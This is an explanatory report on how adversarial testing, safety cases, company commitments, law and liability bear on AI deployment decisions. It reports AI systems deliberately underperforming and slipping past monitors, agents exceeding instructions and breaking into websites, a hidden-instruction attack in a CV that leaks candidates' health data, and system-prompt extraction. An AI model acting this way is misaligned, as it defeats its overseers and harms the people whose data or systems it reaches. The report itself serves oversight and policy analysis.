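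If each of the three figures could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the worst combination gives 5.4 events a year and the best gives fewer than one in a hundred years. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so a more realistic range is about 0.03 to 1.3 events a year. Measuring the attack success rate more precisely would hardly narrow that range, so the developer should probably spend the next month studying real misuse instead of running more attacks.

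To decide whether to deploy, a developer who expects 0.2 events a year also needs to know how bad each one would be. If each would cost a company $1 million, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, which the benefits of a useful product could easily outweigh. Very few products would be beneficial enough to justify the same rate of events if each could kill thousands of people.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

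A safety case builds such an estimate into a written argument. It begins with the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer. The developer's red team estimates how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses this in a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse the safeguards prevent. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release so it can respond quickly if the safeguards become easier to beat.

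The invented chain can serve as a small example. Suppose the developer has decided to accept at most 0.1 harmful events a year. At 0.2, it can't make its case with the tested safeguards alone. It could add identity checks that halve the number of serious attempts, and monitoring that stops half of the successful ones before they lead to harm. The estimate is now

500 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 events a year.

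The developer needs evidence for the new figures too. It might compare account records before and after the identity checks, and send its own disguised attacks to measure how often the monitoring catches them.

The argument also depends on how fast the developer responds to new attacks. Suppose somebody publishes a jailbreak that works half the time. If the developer takes 30 days to block it, the year's expected total rises from 0.05 to about 0.15, which exceeds the limit. If the developer takes three days, the total rises to only about 0.06. Having a team on call can therefore matter as much to residual risk as a better test result before release.

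Multiplying these figures assumes that the monitoring catches attacks that beat the safeguards as often as it catches others. If the disguise that gets an attack past a filter also hides it from the monitoring, the monitoring may stop none of the attacks that beat the safeguards, and the estimate goes back up to 0.1. Developers can check this by testing the safeguards and monitoring together and counting how many attacks that beat the first also beat the second.

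Another worry is that developers write their own safety cases and usually want to release the model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that a company couldn't game. Independent auditors are the obvious remedy, and a company could also pay people to attack the safety case as red teams attack the model. But thezvi is right that audits won't have much effect unless someone can act when they find problems.

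Critics could also object that a figure like 0.05 looks exact when most of its inputs are guesses. Anyone who releases a system without a safety case also relies on guesses, but nobody else can see them. This reply is good only if the developer publishes a range for each input and states which inputs would reverse the decision if they changed, since the guesses stay hidden when readers see only the final number.

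A safety case also covers only the dangers that someone thought to include. The developer can list events that would invalidate the case, such as a new kind of incident or a new tool for the model, and agree to withdraw or restrict the system when one occurs. This limits the damage from an omitted danger, but only after someone notices it.

### Scores and vetoes

Bousetouane, who works for a company that makes software for evaluating agents, proposes a single score instead. His index rates an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with rules, and the deploying company's control over it. It combines the four ratings with a geometric mean, which penalises a low rating more than an ordinary average does. For example, ratings of 95, 90, 90 and 20 average 74, but their geometric mean is about 63.

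Some faults block release whatever the score, including a critical safety failure, a prohibited use, and missing evidence that the rules require. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because a good average can't make up for an agent that nobody can switch off. It also prevents an agent from passing when nobody has checked its compliance.

The score itself is harder to use because it isn't measured in units of harm. A company therefore can't compare a score of 80 with the benefits of release or put it into the rule above. Bousetouane reports that the index helped to separate riskier from safer set-ups in healthcare and finance, but the failures it predicted were in his own company's test software, so this doesn't show how well it predicts harm in actual use.

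### Setting the criteria before the test

Suppose the school promises to release the helper only if fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, and the result is 1.3%. With term starting on Monday, somebody rereads the failures, decides that half were mild and recalculates the rate as 0.65%. The recalculation may be fair, but nobody would have reread the transcripts so carefully if the result had been 0.7%. If the school had defined a mild failure before the test, it would have had less room to choose the answer it wanted.

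AI companies have tried to commit themselves in this way. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure consumers couldn't easily get that help. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do.

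Testing can demonstrate a capability, but it can't prove that there is "no easy way" around the safeguards. That phrase is also too vague to be a pass mark. A usable criterion might require five expert teams to first break a known weak system in at least nine out of ten tries, then spend 40 hours each on the system being tested without finding a universal jailbreak.

Amodei made a related proposal in September. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, once a model reached a defined capability threshold, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before deploying it or making it more capable.

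A company can also change its own criteria. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

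The revision came months before the release, so the company wasn't simply changing its criteria after a bad result. Developers also learn things that show their old criteria were misguided. But a commitment gives outsiders little assurance if the company can revise it alone. It would give more if the company had to announce each change prominently, explain it, and apply it only to models it hadn't yet tested.

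### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had set a criterion for dangerous hacking ability before it released GPT-6 Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

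In expert-led trials, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. These results led OpenAI to conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and to delay parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

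OpenAI had no similarly clear test for whether those safeguards were enough. It judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but its announcement doesn't give a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks or a minimum acceptable cost of finding one. Many of the results it cites compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. A better score than Sol's doesn't by itself show that the residual risk is lower, because Astra can do more damage when an attack succeeds. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as often as Sol. If each successful attack on Astra did five times as much harm, the risk would be about the same.

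The release therefore also depended on measures outside the model. OpenAI initially limited the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It made Astra refuse more requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI also monitors the model whenever customers let it use tools, which takes significant computing power. The company expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It accepted this inconvenience to honest users to make misuse harder, a choice it could not have derived from any test result.

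OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI responds that it had told the model to evade monitoring in most of these cases, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

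That is a reasonable argument for preferring Astra to Sol if other things are equal. It is less convincing as an argument that testing and monitoring make up for each other's failures. If Astra recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence, and if it can hide its reasoning, monitoring is less likely to catch behaviour the test missed. A safety case for Astra should therefore not multiply the failure rates of testing and monitoring as if they were independent.

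### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which is useful, but OpenAI had to weigh this benefit against unauthorised behaviour.

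The decision rule requires less evidence of a fault when a delay would do little harm. This delay did relatively little because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and lost only the difference between the two versions. Other events probably influenced the decision too. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. Its president was also due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement.

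Jain's mention of a bar suggests that OpenAI had some standard. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, likewise reports that OpenAI, in a document of 18 November, attributed the postponement to needing more time to meet its safety criteria. But "didn't quite" could describe a model that failed one scenario in a thousand or one in ten. Outsiders can't tell how strict the bar was without knowing the threshold, when OpenAI set it, and the model's score.

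OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November for professional use and for building into other products. AISI's network test leaves little doubt that this version is capable, but how it will behave is harder to judge because it is more aware of being tested.

According to Exame, OpenAI told Axios that it has adopted safety requirements that may delay launches. Presumably GPT-6.2 Astra met them, but Exame's account doesn't identify the requirements or explain what had improved since 6.1. The most useful evidence would be both versions' results on the same tests of unauthorised behaviour, compared with a threshold OpenAI had set before testing either. Some of those tests would have to be new, to guard against overfitting.

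### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced delays at Anthropic, but news reports disagreed about what the company had delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause in release, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes a delay in training.

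Amodei's essay resolves this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces in full the passage on the six weeks. That passage is about pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Johnson quotes another passage, in which Amodei describes two further decisions. Scripps News correctly reports the pause in releases and the delay in pretraining as separate.

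| What Anthropic held back | Amodei's reason | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had | Satisfactory progress by January, or the delay continues |
| General release of some new frontier models | Filters against misuse were below the standard that more capable models require | Better filters |
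| Full internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening its monitoring and controls | Amodei gives no date |

Adversarial testing can't have played the same part in all three decisions. Anthropic could attack its misuse filters and find them inadequate, so test results probably contributed directly to the pause in releases. The decision about pretraining had to rest on other evidence, such as tests of earlier models and the state of the company's security, because nobody can red-team a model that doesn't exist yet. Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted that decision.

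The planned work also goes beyond testing. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has set up restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal a model, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Preventing theft matters because even a model that resists every jailbreak is dangerous if someone can copy it and remove its safeguards.

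Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he gives no comparable figure for the harm the delay might prevent. He also claims in his essay that Anthropic can build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of why he believes this, or of how he would notice if it stopped being true, and asks for "a much better safety case".

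Anthropic was right to raise its standard before training began. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It concedes that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its 26 October stock-market filing, where false statements carry legal risk. The filing is decent evidence that Anthropic postponed the training, but it can't show that the standard is high enough or that Anthropic will have met it when training starts.

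Outside evaluators could help check that. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", although thezvi says the labs' evaluators get less in practice, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. If the evaluators knew in advance the criteria for starting the training run, they could publish whether Anthropic had met them in January without revealing how the model works.

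Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their companies may never release some of their newest models because they are harder to control in internal tests. According to Exame, Anthropic responded that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were undergoing an internal test at OpenAI. A company that decides not to release a model therefore still has to decide who may run it, with which tools and under what monitoring.

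## Can adversarial testing show that a system complies with the law?

Adversarial testing can prove that a company has met some of its legal duties, but for others it only provides evidence. A company can't change the law by itself, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the standards by which they delayed their models and can rewrite them.

Suppose the school's contract requires the contractor to attack the homework helper every quarter and file a report, and also requires the helper to be adequately resistant to tricks. Four dated reports with transcripts prove that the contractor met the testing requirement. They are only evidence about whether the helper is adequately resistant, and weak evidence if the testers tried few prompts or the contractor has updated the helper since. A single leaked answer doesn't settle that question either, because "adequately" leaves room for some failures.

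AI laws contain both kinds of duty, often within the same article.

### Duties to test and to keep records

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also record serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

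A developer can use a good log to prove that it carried out and documented tests. The log must also show that the tests were aimed at finding and reducing systemic risks, as the article requires. A developer who only checked whether its model swears would have documented adversarial testing without meeting that requirement. An old list of prompts may not be state of the art either, since Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had stopped nearly every attack on such a list.

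Developers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Developers who follow neither a code nor a standard have to convince the Commission in another way. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A contract and a report can prove that outsiders tested the model, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

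Most state-level duties in the United States concern disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. For each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so each developer largely writes the standard it must meet.

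thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". That is a reasonable worry, although a company has an innocent reason to promise less in the legal document, since breaking it can bring a fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers don't yet have to follow it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not have complied with that ban just by filing test records, because the model itself had to be free of unreasonable risk. The amended law is closer to California's, with published frameworks and incident reports. According to Slashdot's *New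 York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), the state is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently, which could produce useful evidence.

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that Illinois goes further and requires safety audits. How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor has to establish. An auditor of the homework helper could check that the contractor ran the tests it reported, which requires only access to the records. The auditor could also repeat some of the attacks to see whether the reported results are right. Judging whether the tests were good enough to justify releasing the helper is much harder, and two competent auditors might disagree. A law that requires "an audit" without saying what it must establish could result in only a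 check that the reported tests were run.

Who the auditors are also matters. California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what auditing involves.

### The White House Accord and NIST's guidance

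Federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

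The signatories commit to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for hacking and for chemical and biological threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports

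An auditor has to assess whether the controls work as intended, so a promise to run tests is not enough. But a control can work as intended and still be too weak. For example, if a school intends its filter to catch nine leaked answers in ten and it does, the auditor can approve the filter even though one leaked answer in ten still reaches a pupil.

The Accord also has no penalties, and according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, which methods to use or whether anyone must publish the results. A company can choose and pay an auditor, receive a critical report and keep it private. The article says an auditor chosen by the company can still do a meaningful review, and describes the Accord mainly as a possible model for legislation. The Accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. As of late October, Congress was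 considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Common standards would make test results easier to compare, but Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that recommends testing systems regularly and documenting the residual risks. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so a company can follow it and still accept a risk that other companies would not. The ten practices for testing agents that NIST and two other agencies issued in October are also voluntary. Guidance like this can still matter legally. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they take account of national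 and international standards, and a court might use such standards to decide what a careful company would have done.

### Duties to reach a result

Article 55 also requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model. Records can show that a developer assessed the risks, but whether its mitigation and cybersecurity are adequate depends on how well they work in practice. A developer that finds a dangerous jailbreak and documents it fully has met its duty to test, but if it then does nothing, the same document is evidence that it failed to mitigate the risk.

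The Code of Practice makes the judgement more systematic. Signatories define measurable levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and allow a safety margin for the limits of their evidence, including what a clean test result can miss. They agree to go ahead with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable. Suppose a developer decides that a universal jailbreak must take an expert at least 20 hours to find. If its testers need 25, the margin is probably too small, because another team could easily be a little faster. Signatories still set the levels themselves, so it is easier for them to prove that they followed their procedure than that it was strict enough.

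The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request that a developer restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The power to evaluate a model is valuable because it lets the Commission check the developer's test record.

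High-risk systems have separate rules, which apply to specific uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services. The homework helper would probably fall under these rules if the school used it to grade pupils, but not if it only explained methods.

Article 9 contains both kinds of duty. It requires tests before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) set beforehand. A record can prove that this happened, and setting the thresholds in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a bad score. The article also requires measures that bring the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level "judged to be acceptable". A signed document can prove that somebody made this judgement but not that it was sound, and the article gives no number to check it against.

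Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The provider has to protect the system against attempts to exploit its weaknesses, such as inputs designed to make it fail. Tests can support the claim that one version's protection is appropriate, but they are poor evidence about a version released months later, which also has to comply.

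Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. Good standards could give companies a more definite criterion to test against than "appropriate", although weak ones would mostly make it easier to comply.

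### A ban that depends on safeguards

Tests can be relevant to a duty to prevent a particular outcome. One example is the ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 concerning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Omnibus's recitals, which guide the interpretation of the law, companies may not offer a system intended to produce such material, or one where it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing.

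Adversarial testing is best at showing that a result is "reproducible". If testers can reliably get a banned image from a system, they have established reproducibility. The company can still argue that its safeguards are adequate, so a successful attack doesn't automatically prove a violation.

According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. They must also account for foreseeable ways to get around them without significant technical modification. This gives testers a rough threat model, which has to include someone who rewords a refused request but probably not someone who retrains the model.

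A company that hasn't tested its safeguards would find it hard to show that they "demonstrably" work. But the recital gives no number for "sufficiently", so the authorities will have to decide how many failures are too many. The company also has to respond when someone reports a way around the safeguards, and tests from before release can't prove that it does.

### What a certificate attests

Buyers often ask for a certificate because they can't test everything themselves. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, attests that an organisation has a management system, including policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a way of correcting problems. The auditor may check that the organisation runs the tests its own procedures call for, but doesn't have to attack the product. The certificate therefore doesn't attest that a particular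 model resists attack.

In *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, Singh (2026) describes a hypothetical office assistant whose vendor provides all the necessary certificates. Weeks after the buyer's security team approves the assistant, an employee in a casual conversation gets it to reveal its entire system prompt, the hidden instructions that control its behaviour. The certificates might all be accurate, but they are about the vendor's organisation, and the buyer would be wrong to treat them as statements about the assistant.

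Some newer standards require tests of the product. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires technical testing at least every quarter, including attacks by outside testers. Such a certificate is better evidence of how a product behaves than one that covers only management, because testers have recently tried to make the product fail.

A quarterly interval is still long for a product that changes every week. If the contractor updates the homework helper each Friday, it releases 13 versions a quarter, and outside testers may see only one. The interval also doesn't determine how good the tests are, so a buyer should ask which version the testers attacked and whether they could find a known fault.

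A certificate's legal effect is limited too. Under Article 55, complying with a European harmonised standard gives a developer a presumption of conformity, but only for the duties that the standard covers. Other certificates can support a developer's case but do not create that presumption.

### A full record and a harmful failure

The following case is invented. A company launches a recruitment assistant in the EU in January 2028, after the high-risk rules for hiring have taken effect. The assistant reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. The company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows AIUC-1. Each quarter, outside testers make 500 attempts to manipulate the assistant, and every attempt fails. In December, an applicant uses white text to hide an instruction in a CV. The assistant follows the instruction and emails the applicant the health details of 40 other candidates.

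| Duty | Where the company stands |
|---|---|
| Test before release, against thresholds set beforehand | Met, if the records show the thresholds, dates and results |
| Test every quarter under AIUC-1 | Met, if the tests had the required scope |
| Identify foreseeable misuse | In question, especially if nobody tested instructions hidden in CVs |
| Bring residual risk to an acceptable level | In question, although a record can show that someone made the judgement |
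| Keep robustness and cybersecurity appropriate throughout the lifecycle | In question |
| Report and correct the failure | Depends on what the company does next |

One serious leak after a clean test record is unsurprising, even if the testers were careful and honest and used realistic attacks. Suppose 1,000 applicants tried hidden instructions during the year, and each attempt had a one-in-2,000 chance of working. The chance of at least one success would be about 39%. An assistant with the same failure rate in testing would pass all 2,000 test attempts about 37% of the time.

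The company may still have broken the law. A rate of one successful attack in 2,000 attempts might be acceptable for an assistant that can only rearrange a list, and far too high for one that can email health records to strangers. The regulator would want to know why the assistant had access to those records and could send them without a person's approval. The company could have removed that ability without running any tests.

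The details of the test record matter more than its length. If all 2,000 attempts were messages typed into a chat window, the record works against the company, because it shows that the testers never tried hidden instructions, a well-known attack that applicants had an obvious motive to use. If the testers tried hidden instructions in September and the company changed the assistant in October, investigators would check whether it retested afterward. If the testers had reported the weakness and the company had postponed the repair, the record would be the regulator's best evidence.

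*Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) sorts compliance failures into three types. The failure is institutional if managers never committed to paying for the right tests, and procedural if the company's policy required a retest after every change but its staff had no process for doing one. If everyone followed a sound process and the assistant still misbehaved, it is a performance failure. The paper also warns against confusing unintended consequences with compliance failure. That distinction holds for the duties to test, because a company can meet them and still get a bad outcome. It gives the company less reassurance under Article 15, because a regulator can ask whether the protection was appropriate even if everyone followed the process.

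The company would have to show the regulator that its system complies with the rules, and a lack of proof that it violates them would not be enough. Its test record would be a useful part of that argument, along with its reasons for giving the assistant those permissions and its response to earlier warnings.

If this company built the assistant on somebody else's general-purpose model, the Article 55 duties would apply to the model's developer, not to the company. The developer might have tested the model thoroughly without connecting it to a recruitment mailbox, so both companies could have complete records even though neither had tested the combination that failed. If the same leak had happened in December 2026, Articles 9 and 15 would not yet have applied, but data protection law would have.

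### Should regulators be able to block a release?

On 30 November, Amodei proposed that US law should go beyond disclosure. His outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems that build their successors, and a controlled pace of development. Mathur reports that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting the federal testing centre CAISSI decide when a pause is warranted.

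He argues that testing should be compulsory because voluntary rules fail if even one leading developer ignores them. If five companies hold back dangerous models and the sixth doesn't, the public is still exposed. Compulsory testing would also reduce the advantage a company gains by testing less than its rivals. The Accord doesn't solve either problem, because a company can leave it without penalty.

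thezvi replies that the major labs already test their models, so a requirement to test changes little unless bad results have consequences. The power to block a release would provide one, but regulators would need a rule for using it. Suppose an agency blocks any homework helper that fails at least once in 500 independent attacks. It would block a helper that fails once in 1,000 attacks about 39% of the time, and approve one that fails once in 200 about 8% of the time. More attacks would make the approvals more reliable, but under the same rule they would also block more of the good helpers. Legislators would have to decide which failures and rates are unacceptable, or let the agency decide.

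Mandatory testing would work best against serious faults that testers can reproduce, but companies might advertise an approval as proof that a model is safe. Licensing only a few testing organisations would also be risky, because one mistake could affect several companies' results, as happened at Irregular.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the regulator would become the single point of failure. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports his argument that Amodei says nothing about keeping officials honest, and that established companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Both dangers are real. Published criteria, written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of dishonest officials. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but large developers could still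 shape the tests to suit their own products.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related concern about Amodei's September essay. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic's interest is a good reason for legislators to write the tests themselves rather than let Anthropic choose them, but it isn't a reason to reject outside testing, which would limit Anthropic's freedom too.

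Other critics find Amodei's proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. If a model could become uncontrollable during training or testing, a test before release would come too late. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring assessments before training and internal use. As with Anthropic's own delay, though, an assessment before training couldn't include attacks on the new model.

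As of early December, Amodei's outline has no legal force. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as "chilly", although Johnson reports that the Democratic leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a priority for the new majority. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. If Congress agreed, Illinois could keep its audits, and developers would have to show which tests met which duty.

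## How do reputation and liability affect what is tested and published?

Even where the law requires testing, companies mostly decide for themselves how hard to look for faults and what to publish about them. Testing can spare a company a public failure. If something goes wrong anyway, the company can use its test records to argue that it took care. But the same records may show that it knew about the fault and released the system regardless.

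### When it is cheaper not to know

Suppose the contractor behind the homework helper thinks there is a 20% chance that the helper has a fault that exposes pupils' private messages. If the fault exists, the contractor will eventually pay $1 million in damages. A $20,000 test would have an 80% chance of finding the fault if it exists. Suppose also that courts make the contractor pay another $1 million if it knew about the fault and left it in place.

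If a repair costs $50,000, testing is worthwhile because it cuts the expected loss from $200,000 (20% of $1 million) to $68,000. That total is $20,000 for the test, $8,000 for expected repairs and $40,000 for faults the test misses.

But a repair might cost $1.5 million, perhaps because the contractor would have to withdraw the helper for a term. The test then raises the expected loss to $300,000. A contractor that finds the fault will repair it, since leaving it would cost $2 million, but the contractor would have saved money by not testing. Courts can remove this advantage by also charging the extra $1 million to a contractor that should have tested and didn't.

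| Who pays the extra $1 million | Cost of repair | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a contractor that knew of the fault | $50,000 | $200,000 | $68,000 |
| Only a contractor that knew of the fault | $1.5 million | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Also a contractor that didn't test | $50,000 | $400,000 | $68,000 |
| Also a contractor that didn't test | $1.5 million | $400,000 | $300,000 |

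A penalty that applies only to known faults discourages testing where repairs are expensive, such as when a developer would have to retrain the whole model. Negligence law partly avoids this problem because courts generally ask what a careful company should have known, as well as what it did know. But courts have few settled standards for deciding which tests a careful AI company would have run.

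### One set of records, two uses

Both sides of a lawsuit can use the same disclosures, as a current case shows. California sued OpenAI in November over the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

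According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. The state thus treats as admissions the same disclosures that OpenAI presents as evidence of care. No court has tested the allegations yet.

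Both uses can be legitimate. A report from August can show that a company responded well to an incident in July, but not that it was careful in June. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. The difference matters because a company can only ignore a sign it has noticed. Internal messages and test logs from those weeks would be better evidence of what OpenAI knew than anything it published later.

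OpenAI also complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the companies that disclose most get sued first, others will disclose less. However, the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, so the suit isn't only penalising openness.

### What privilege protects

In US lawsuits, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. These could include a red-team report or an email postponing a repair until after launch. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get or give legal advice, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. The contractor could withhold a letter asking its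 lawyer about leaked answers, but an employee who had to testify about whether the helper leaks answers couldn't refuse just because the letter discussed it.

A separate rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Capital One relied on this rule to withhold a report on its 2019 data breach, which its lawyers had arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, largely because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

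Routine red teaming results will probably be hard to protect from disclosure in litigation, because developers test before each release whether or not they expect a lawsuit. An investigation that lawyers set up after a particular incident has a better chance of protection. A separate US rule encourages repairs by generally preventing plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence. It doesn't protect a report written before the accident that recommended the repair.

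### Safety claims and the FTC inquiry

Companies can also get into legal trouble by claiming more than their tests support. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. If an advertisement refers to a certain level of evidence, for example by saying "tests prove", the company needs at least that much. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, testing had found it 53% accurate on general text.

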